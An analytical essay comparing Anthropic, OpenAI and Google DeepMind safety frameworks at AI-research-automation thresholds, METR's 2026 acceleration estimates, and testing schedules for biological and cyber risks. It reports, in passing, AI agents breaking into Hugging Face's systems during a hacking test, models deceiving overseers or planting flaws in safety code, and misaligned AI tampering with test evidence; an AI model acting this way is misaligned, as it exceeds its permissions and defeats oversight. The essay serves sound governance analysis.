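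Anthropic can fall short of its own recommendation, but it must still discuss publicly, in its Risk Reports, whether it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended standard. If it concludes that AI poses a high risk across the industry but carries on partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain the benefits of continuing. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

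### When Anthropic promises to delay

Appendix A of the policy contains Anthropic's only firm promises to hold back development. They depend on what its competitors are doing.

One duty applies when Anthropic has a clear lead, meaning that it has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop another. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendation. The duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

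The other applies when every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument of that kind. If Anthropic has strong evidence of this, it must match or exceed its competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it does. Anthropic also makes a weaker commitment that does not depend on the research threshold. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

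These promises don't cover the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has a close competitor whose safety measures are weak or unknown. One close competitor with weak measures is enough to keep both promises from applying, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. Secrecy has the same effect, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about what other companies are doing and concedes that it will often lack this information. With several companies racing to automate AI research, Anthropic will rarely be able to establish either condition.

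In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves it free to pause but does not require it to.

### OpenAI's High level adds very little

OpenAI attaches different safeguards to the High level in each of its three categories. AI self-improvement has the fewest.

| Category at High | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
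|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Before external deployment | No |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI's security controls include strict limits on access, layers of defence, round-the-clock monitoring, simulated attacks and independent audits. OpenAI does not tie them to a RAND level, and it applies the same list to a High model in any category. A model rated High for cybersecurity must therefore already have these controls, so a High rating for self-improvement adds no new security requirement. OpenAI says it deployed the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, so the first self-improvement threshold probably has no practical effect on security for its leading models.

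OpenAI treats the level mainly as a deadline for preparing for Critical, which makes its approach less careless than it sounds. But OpenAI does not define how much preparation is enough or what happens if it has prepared too little.

Outside scrutiny of the rating has also been limited. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator in the GPT-5.5 system card. Biology had two and cybersecurity had three, including government institutes in both cases. The critique argues that independent bodies should decide whether a company has crossed the threshold, since the company profits from continuing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which METR and three other organisations evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the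 company. The pilot gives outsiders a much closer view of the safeguards, but OpenAI itself still decides when a model has crossed the self-improvement threshold.

### OpenAI's existing cross-domain requirements

OpenAI already has rules under which a finding in one area leads to action in another, but it does not link self-improvement to biology or hacking.

The clearest example is the cybersecurity rule in the table above. When a model reaches High for hacking, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because such a model might disable the company's other controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent commentary, reads the rule the same way but qualifies its reading with "probably".

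Another rule concerns long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions that could cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack. If a model with this ability is also High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI calls for a safeguards report on misalignment. Self-improvement is a tracked category, so an autonomous model that had crossed only the High threshold for self-improvement would need the report. This rule is weaker than the cybersecurity rule because OpenAI lists it as a "potential response" in a category that it is still researching.

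A report of this kind must identify each plausible way a misaligned model could cause severe harm and give at least one reason why it would fail. OpenAI might argue that the model cannot work alone for long enough, that it reliably follows instructions, that monitors would catch it, or that it lacks the necessary access. OpenAI also suggests ways to test such claims. To test monitoring, testers could train an agent to misbehave, or play the part of a misbehaving agent themselves, and measure how often the monitors detect the harmful actions.

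OpenAI has a similar response for models that undermine their own safeguards, for example by deceiving the systems that oversee them or planting flaws in safety code. If such a model is also High or Critical in a tracked category, the case for its safeguards must hold up despite that ability. OpenAI might therefore have to reconsider its defences against biological misuse after a finding about deception, even if the model's knowledge of biology had not changed.

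These rules show that a framework built around separate categories can include a cross-domain requirement. Version 2 has no such rule for self-improvement, but OpenAI could write one in the same form. When a model reaches High in self-improvement, OpenAI would check whether the existing biological and cyber safeguards would still be adequate for the next model.

### What OpenAI's halt means in practice

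At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A halt would also stop its models from becoming more dangerous in biology and hacking, so OpenAI does not need a cross-domain rule at this level.

OpenAI does not explain whether the halt applies to one model or to all its frontier development. Taken literally, the wording ends the halt once the company has specified the safeguards. A separate rule requires it to have adequate safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model, so specifying them is not enough. But version 2 of the framework does not describe the Critical standard, an omission that both independent commentaries point out.

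Astra is the only model to have reached Critical in any category, in its case cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that level. OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and it began monitoring all agentic use of the model.

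Other pauses followed an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents, while taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer, but continued smaller-scale training in the meantime. It restarted the large run on 28 August and declared on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

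OpenAI treated the Critical level as a reason to stop particular activities until each was secure enough, and the main run had already resumed by the time it formally declared the threshold crossed. That may have been sensible for hacking, where isolating the model from the internet removes much of the danger. The same approach would be harder for self-improvement, because the risky activity is AI research itself. A partial pause that let AI agents continue their research would leave the source of the acceleration in place.

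OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. Astra's safeguards covered both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, which gives some idea of what a Critical standard might contain. OpenAI has not published a Critical standard for self-improvement.

OpenAI can change even its stated requirements. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that category. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

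OpenAI's other documents do not fill the gap. The Frontier Governance Framework includes self-improvement under loss of control, and OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk after safeguards is too high. But the framework is mainly for external deployment and covers internal use only in some cases. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Like Anthropic's recommendations, the proposal is for the industry and does not change the company's duties under version 2.

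### Google DeepMind requires a safety case for internal use

Google DeepMind recommends RAND level 3 security for its acceleration CCL and level 4 for its automation CCL. Level 3 may include controls that prevent anyone from accessing the model weights on their own. Level 4 may add isolation of the weights and stronger protection for data centres. These recommendations are for the whole field, but Google DeepMind can accept a lower level for itself if it judges its security adequate, for example because that security matches what other companies give similar models. If every company judged its security by this comparison, all of them could stay at the same low level.

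Google DeepMind is stricter about safeguards on how people use a model. Once a model reaches a research CCL, the company must produce a safety case, and an internal governance body must accept it before any external or high-risk internal deployment. High-risk internal deployment includes using the model to automate AI research or build internal security systems.

For biology, hacking and manipulation, Google DeepMind requires a safety case only before external deployment. A research CCL extends this requirement to the model's use inside the company, where the research acceleration happens. It also adds some protection against other dangers, because the safeguards considered may include measures against large-scale misuse as well as monitoring and alignment training, and the assessment can account for how the model's capabilities might improve later. However, Google DeepMind does not have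 to produce new evidence on biology or hacking unless the model also reaches a CCL in that domain or one of the lower levels the company tracks.

The requirement has two large gaps. Google DeepMind does not need a safety case to continue developing a model, so it can train a more capable one while staff work on the safety case for using the current one. And since a model reaches the acceleration level only after the company has used it to speed up AI development, the safety case may come too late for the use that triggered it. The earlier alert thresholds could give staff time to prepare.

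Google DeepMind's framework does not explicitly require a halt. But its security condition, unlike the safety case, applies to further development as well as deployment. If the company decided that its security was inadequate, it could not deem the risk of continuing acceptable under its own rules. This is close to a duty to stop, although the company itself decides whether its security is adequate.

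Google DeepMind is also the only one of the three to connect the pace of progress directly to testing in other domains. Its safety buffer is the distance between a model's current capabilities and a CCL, and it has to be large enough to last until the next full assessment. When Google DeepMind judges that models are improving too fast for this buffer, it may test them more often or adjust its alert thresholds, but it doesn't have to do either. The option covers biology and hacking as well as AI research and doesn't depend on a research CCL, so Google DeepMind could use it at the first signs of acceleration.

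### How the three compare

The table shows what each company's framework requires at its research automation thresholds. It leaves out legal reporting duties and safeguards that apply only after a separate finding about biology or hacking risks.

| Response | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing in other domains | No faster schedule | No faster schedule | Optional, if progress outruns the safety buffer |
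| Broader safeguards | Goals for security, logging and red-teaming; protection against all catastrophic misuse recommended to the industry | High: security controls only. Critical: promised but not specified | Higher security recommended; safeguards required for external and high-risk internal deployment |
| Halt | Promised only with a clear lead or if all competitors have strong safety measures | High: no. Critical: promised until safeguards are specified | No explicit halt, but security must be adequate for development to continue |
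| Safety case | Recommended to the industry; promised only with a clear lead | High: only a misalignment report for autonomous models, as a potential response. Critical: not specified | Promised for external and high-risk internal deployment, but not further development |
| Government notice | None specific to this threshold | None specific to this threshold | An aim, if the model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |

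The bottom row is the emptiest. Google DeepMind "aims" to share information only after a model has reached a CCL and the company has concluded that the danger is both material and unmitigated, so the aim would not apply if the company believed its safeguards were working. Anthropic plans to share threat assessments and policy proposals with policymakers when models can help create novel biological weapons, but has no equivalent plan for automated research. In August, OpenAI committed to working with government agencies on testing Astra, but it did so in response to a cyber finding, and its framework does not require this for self-improvement.

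Which company has the strictest rules depends on how far AI progress has accelerated. The company in the first section, whose progress has reached 2.5 times its old rate, would need a safety case under Google DeepMind's rules before using the model in further high-risk research. Under Anthropic's, it would need an outside review if it redacted its Risk Report heavily, and would have to delay only in unusual competitive conditions. Under OpenAI's, it would need security controls that it probably already had. At five times the 2024 pace, OpenAI would have to halt development, Google DeepMind could continue if it judged its security adequate, and Anthropic's duties would stay the same.

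None of these rules would require the company to repeat a biology test or strengthen a cyber safeguard when it is progressing at 2.5 times its old rate. It might do both anyway, since all three companies can do more than their frameworks require, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos Preview. But staff who wanted to delay a release to retest the model could not cite a rule requiring the delay.

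All three companies also make some of their protection depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic will not commit to its strictest standard alone, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer is more careless, and Google DeepMind can treat its security as adequate because it matches the rest of the field. The argument for this is reasonable in domains such as biology, where a safeguard on one model achieves less if criminals can use an equally capable model without it. It is weaker for research automation, because a competitor's poor security does not make a company's own misaligned model or malicious insider less dangerous.

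The frameworks also require few measures between ordinary practice and emergency response. Anthropic has a single research threshold and has so far only suggested that earlier ones, with lighter measures, may be sensible. Adding an early threshold is not enough if crossing it triggers few requirements. OpenAI's High level comes early, and its definition is fairly easy to apply, but a model can cross it without changing anything the company has to do about biology or hacking.

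## Anthropic's declaration of November 2026 and where OpenAI and Google DeepMind stand

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors, in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing, that it had met its research automation threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. In August, it had told the public that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace. Its estimate then was already very close to double, so the evidence had changed less than the two statements suggest.

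### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August, covering its models up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. Anthropic's models had reached the ceiling of its best task-based tests, so it had to rely more on signs of how fast its research was progressing.

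Those signs pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", according to the public version quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, but it believed that AI had since been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

The private version was less reassuring. It put Anthropic's central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

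METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. The review also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

No measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that the company was still well below 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and that seems right.

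Anthropic then rewrote one paragraph of its prospectus twice. In the original filing of 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that it had failed to notice one in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

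A research threshold can give early warning of other dangers, such as those from biology and hacking, only if the company notices when its research speeds up. On 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not noticed at least one acceleration until afterwards. It told investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". This lag is a good reason to let expectations count towards the threshold, but it also means that the declaration is based on forecasts.

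### What METR measured inside Anthropic

METR published its review on 5 November together with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is the main outside evidence on how fast Anthropic is moving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's methods. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

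METR had deep but incomplete access. It saw benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to its unreleased models.

METR tracked progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic has made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

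That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests this figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It is uncertain how well these benchmark gains carry over to messier work, such as planning a laboratory project.

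The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the results from public models alone. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation much harder to defend. An outsider who followed only released models would have had reason for concern later, and on weaker evidence.

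METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

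Some forecasters had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If specialists in this question underestimated the pace, the people who plan biological and cyber safeguards may well have too.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's study. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. The redacted evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models.

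According to METR, Anthropic said it kept the details confidential because they might help its competitors speed up. The concern is serious, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help competitors do the same. But the forecasts are also the most important evidence for a declaration based on expectations. Anthropic has not told the public which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

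METR disclosed two other limits. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

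### Has Anthropic observed a doubling, or only expected one?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the study and Anthropic's policy that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold already looked crossed. Mowshowitz agrees. The case is that METR estimated roughly a doubling, thought AI was probably the main cause, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

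However, METR's attribution makes an *observed* doubling harder to establish than the figure of 1.9 suggests. Anthropic's rule compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions, which may differ from the old pace. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, other causes account for the remaining 0.18, so the pace without AI would have been 1.18 times the old one. The actual pace is then only about 1.6 times the pace without AI (1.9 divided by 1.18).

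With the same 80 per cent share, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to be double the rate without AI. That is near the top of METR's confidence interval, but still inside it.

This calculation assumes that the causes add together, and the answer depends on AI's share of the acceleration. If AI had caused all of it, twice the old pace would be enough. AI may also have helped somewhat before October 2025, in which case the true baseline is lower and the acceleration larger. Still, on METR's central figures, an observed doubling is possible but not the best guess. An expected doubling is much easier to defend, since it requires only some further acceleration of the kind METR thought possible. Anthropic's decision to rely on expectation was therefore reasonable.

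### Why one model can miss a threshold that the company has met

The day before the declaration, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, the company concluded that the model had not met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." It added that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects strongly to this finding, which came only days after METR's study. Zinner thinks both of Anthropic's statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. That logic is right, but the two statements show a fault in the policy, which ties some consequences to the threshold and others to a model.

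The outside review rule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) depends on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes "crosses the threshold" for automated AI research. This definition works for the replacement route, since a particular model either can or cannot do the work of the research staff, but not for a doubled rate of progress. Many models, together with people and computing power, produce that rate, so no single model crosses the threshold.

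On a narrow reading, the declaration does not designate any model as highly capable. Anthropic based it on future models and said its newest released model did not qualify. The deletion of the sentence about current models doesn't settle the matter, because removing a denial does not designate a model.

The text also gives some support to a broader reading. Anthropic writes that the threshold "is intended to reflect our definition of highly capable models", which suggests that the threshold and the definition should apply together. If so, once Anthropic has met the threshold, at least its most capable model in use should count as highly capable. This reading also fits the rule's purpose better, because METR's study describes the situation in which outside review is most useful.

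| Consequence | What triggers it | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|
| Company plan for security, logging, alignment assessments and red-teaming | Meeting the threshold | Yes, though much of it consists of goals |
| Public discussion of the threshold and of whether Anthropic meets its recommended standard | Every Risk Report | Yes, in the next report |
| Outside review of every section | A highly capable model in a heavily redacted report | Only on the broader reading |
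| Delay because of a clear lead | A highly capable model, now or imminently, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Very unlikely |
| Delay to match careful competitors | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain catastrophic risk | Unlikely |

The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. If Anthropic takes all the time its policy allows, any outside reviewers' comments could arrive in March, about four months after the declaration. At double the old rate, the company would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in about eight months.

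The narrow reading could delay the review further. Risk Reports cover public models, but must cover an internal model only if its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of earlier models. They do not cover a model that is only forecast. Anthropic could therefore declare the threshold met because of a future model, then wait until that model was running inside the company before treating any model as highly capable.

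The delay may matter little for automated research itself, because METR has already read the private version of the August report's section on it and published its objections. It matters more for biology, because METR reviewed only that section, while a full review under the policy must cover all of them, including the assessment of biological and chemical weapons. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a full review at any time, so Anthropic does not need to rewrite its policy to get one. A simpler solution would be for Anthropic to state that meeting the threshold by either route means its most capable model in use counts as highly capable.

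### What Anthropic has done about biology and hacking

In its 10 November filing, Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that further reports would follow. Neither statement commits it to a new biological or cyber test. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. "Activated" suggests the company had emergency measures ready to switch on, but the policy provides none. Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, but version 3.4 was still the newest listed, so the gap in the definition of a highly capable model remains.

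Anthropic's chief executive has focused on the pace of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has taken first steps towards following the rest voluntarily. In October, before the declaration, the company promised a policy on the pace of research by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

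Anthropic had already met one of the biology goals in its company plan. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October, almost three months early, it met its goal of matching its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks. It had built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. This is a real improvement in one of the domains that faster research might make more dangerous. But the goal covered only chemical and biological weapons, so meeting it is little evidence about Anthropic's filters for hacking.

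The Mythos 5.2 system card contains the latest evidence on whether biology is catching up. In one exercise, participants had 16 hours to work with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. They estimated 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released only weeks earlier.

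The plans were still weak. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher score would have changed that conclusion.

That question becomes more pressing as research speeds up. If Anthropic had said that a feasibility score of 6 would trigger stronger safeguards, it could estimate how many months remained before a model reached that score, at the old pace and at the new one. Without such a threshold, the people responsible for biological safeguards cannot work out how long they have, even with an accurate measure of acceleration. The time a model saves experts is an unreliable substitute. It rose by almost four fifths between Opus 5.5 and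 Mythos 5.2, but these are different classes of model, and a model can save experts weeks of reading without making a weapon any easier to build.

Anthropic relies on restricted access to limit hacking risks. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement as for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with a safeguarded version for everyone and a less restricted one for approved users. Anthropic had recently expanded the programmes through which organisations apply for access. These safeguards are substantial, but they predate the declaration and are based on what the model can already do.

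### OpenAI has reached its lower level

OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, which is the lower of its two research automation thresholds. It has not rated any model Critical, the higher threshold.

The rating concerns how much one model helps researchers, while Anthropic's finding concerns the company's pace, so the rating doesn't show which company has accelerated more. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 doesn't show this either, because it pools Anthropic's models with those of all other developers. Mowshowitz considers METR's findings consistent with what OpenAI has been saying. If OpenAI has sped up as much as Anthropic, it could meet Anthropic's definition of doubled progress while remaining at High under its own framework.

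### Google DeepMind's silence and Anthropic's lead

As far as is known, Google DeepMind has not announced that any of its models has reached the acceleration or automation CCL. This is weak evidence that the company hasn't accelerated, because it judges its own pace and could reach the acceleration level without telling any government. On an ordinary reading, the pace METR estimated for Anthropic would reach that level.

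Whether Anthropic must delay anything depends largely on where these two competitors stand. Its forecasts may satisfy the first condition for a delay based on a clear lead, since it may be about to have a highly capable model. It cannot meet the second condition, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, while OpenAI already has a model at High and Google DeepMind's pace is unknown. Anthropic judged itself by what it expects of future models, and if it judges OpenAI the same way, it can hardly be sure that OpenAI is not close behind.

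## Testing biological and cyber capabilities more often

The mildest response to crossing a research automation threshold is to run biological and cyber capability evaluations more often and on more checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). The developer would also test models that it uses only internally. It would keep its safeguards the same unless the results showed that it needed stronger ones.

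Testing more often, using harder tests and widening safety margins are separate measures. More frequent tests shorten the time a new capability can go unnoticed. Harder tests let staff tell two strong models apart when both score near the maximum on the old tests. A wider safety margin means acting while a model is further from the danger level, which gives staff more time to prepare. Anthropic also uses the term for its filters. In September 2026, it chose a "wider safety margin" for hacking requests to Fable 5.1, so the filters kept blocking some harmless requests while staff worked on making the filters more accurate.

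### Released models and internal models

For released models, testing more often would change little, because companies already test at each major launch. Anthropic reported chemical and biological evaluations for Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. It published further evaluations under its safety policy with Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Opus 5 on 24 July, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These six reports were an average of 33 days apart. Some of the models were no more capable than their predecessors, but even the two Mythos releases were only ten weeks apart.

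More frequent testing could add most for internal models. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release, The Next Web reported. A schedule that ties tests to launches might never cover such a model, even if hundreds of employees used it every day.

OpenAI already covers part of this gap. Its framework applies to agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the capability frontier. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI also selects a checkpoint to test during development. Google DeepMind requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment. For later versions, it checks after each round of post-training (training that follows the main run) whether general performance has risen materially, and it may then run lighter versions of its danger tests. It can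 also test more often when progress is fast.

A developer that crossed the threshold could close the rest of the gap by requiring every model to go through the automated biological and cyber tests before wide internal use. The timing matters because Anthropic had Mythos Preview in wide internal use for six weeks before announcing it.

### How far apart the tests should be

Anthropic's former rule is a useful starting point. It called for a full reassessment after a 4-fold gain in effective compute or six months of improvements to a trained model. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, a 4-fold gain takes 12 × log 4 ÷ log G months.

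On Anthropic's illustrative baseline, G is 9 and the interval is 7.6 months. At double the rate of progress, G is 81, or 9 squared, so its logarithm doubles and the interval halves to 3.8 months. The table extends the calculation to the faster rates discussed in the first section.

| Pace relative to baseline | Gain in a year | Time to a 4-fold gain | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 7.6 months | 3-fold |
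| 2 | 81-fold | 3.8 months | 9-fold |
| 2.5 | 243-fold | 3.0 months | 16-fold |
| 5 | About 59,000-fold | 1.5 months | 243-fold |

When a set amount of capability progress triggers each test, faster progress brings the next test forward without anyone having to decide that research has sped up. On a fixed calendar, faster progress means that models change more between tests. A company that tests every six months would test after a 3-fold gain at the baseline pace and after a 9-fold gain at double that pace.

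The self-adjusting schedule also has the advantage of working even if the company doesn't notice that it has crossed the threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed it, but Anthropic did not tell investors this until its filing of 10 November. If they had, and progress was running at double the baseline, effective compute grew slightly more than 4-fold between those dates. In that case, a rule that shortened the interval only after the filing would have missed a round of tests.

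But effective compute is hard to measure, since staff must estimate how much more efficient their algorithms have become. Outsiders usually can't check that estimate, but they can check a date. The old rule combined both kinds of trigger, and that still looks like the best design. Tests would be due after a set gain in capability or a set number of months, whichever came first. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy schedules its Risk Reports only by calendar, with extra analyses for certain models.

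Biological and cyber capabilities also may not improve in step with effective compute. Mythos Preview's cyber abilities improved sharply while its biological abilities changed much less. A sudden improvement on a quick cyber test should therefore trigger the full cyber assessment, even if effective compute hasn't grown enough to require it.

### How much warning the tests give

More frequent testing can recover some of the time lost to faster progress, but the safety margin limits how much. Anthropic's early testing method included a 6-fold buffer, meant to trigger an alarm while a model was still well short of a dangerous capability. Suppose the alarm level is one-sixth of the danger level in effective compute, and staff test after every 4-fold increase.

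In the worst case, a model scores slightly below the alarm level in one test. By the next test it has gained 4-fold, and a further 1.5-fold gain would bring it to the danger level. Staff then have 2.2 months to prepare safeguards at the baseline pace, or 1.1 months at double that pace.

If the company tests after every 2-fold gain instead, at least a 3-fold gain remains when the alarm sounds, which takes three months at double the pace. In this worst case, more frequent testing more than makes up for the faster progress. But even continuous testing could provide at most the full 6-fold buffer, which lasts 9.8 months at the baseline pace and 4.9 months at double. To restore the 9.8 months at double the pace, the company would need a 36-fold buffer.

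These figures assume that dangerous capabilities increase smoothly with effective compute, and they may not. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024 partly because the science of evaluations was too immature to set its size. It instead asked staff for informal estimates of how further progress would affect evaluation results. That is reasonable, but the estimates need to account for the new pace of research, because staff who assume the old pace will think they have twice as long as they do.

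### The 2024 checkpoint

Anthropic once had a threshold that led to more testing instead of automatic safeguards. Its first policy, by contrast, automatically required stronger safeguards for any model that reached a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep operating without human help.

In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would evaluate the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster. Anthropic explained that it had originally chosen these capabilities as a trigger while it worked out what the threats were. It had since concluded that they did not justify its ASL-3 protections at the levels it first considered.

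The same reasoning applies to research automation and biology. A model that speeds up AI research can't necessarily help make a virus, so it would be odd to apply biological safeguards automatically when a model crosses the research automation threshold. But the crossing makes it more likely that a model that can help make a virus will arrive soon, which is a reason for a checkpoint. Anthropic's checkpoint is only a partial precedent, because it covered one set of autonomous capabilities and didn't require retesting in a different risk domain.

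Version 3.4 no longer includes the checkpoint. Anthropic probably dropped it in the complete rewrite of February 2026, since the company's list of changes doesn't include its removal. OpenAI's framework does include the preparation part. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on the safeguards before formally deciding that the model has crossed it.

### Why Anthropic tested less often

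The best argument against more frequent testing comes from Anthropic's experience. In 2024, it lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six because frequent testing was crowding out better tests.

If the pace of progress doubled, that relief would disappear. Three months would bring the same 3-fold gain that six months bring at the baseline pace. To test its models after no more progress than the six-month rule had allowed, a company would have to return to the three-month schedule that had overloaded its staff.

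AI could now do much of the extra work. It can write test code, run the tests and sort the results, and a company whose research has sped up presumably has plenty of AI labour available. It is harder to find more people to design biological trials, recruit participants and judge the results. The more of the testing AI does, the more the company has to worry that a misaligned system may have tampered with the evidence.

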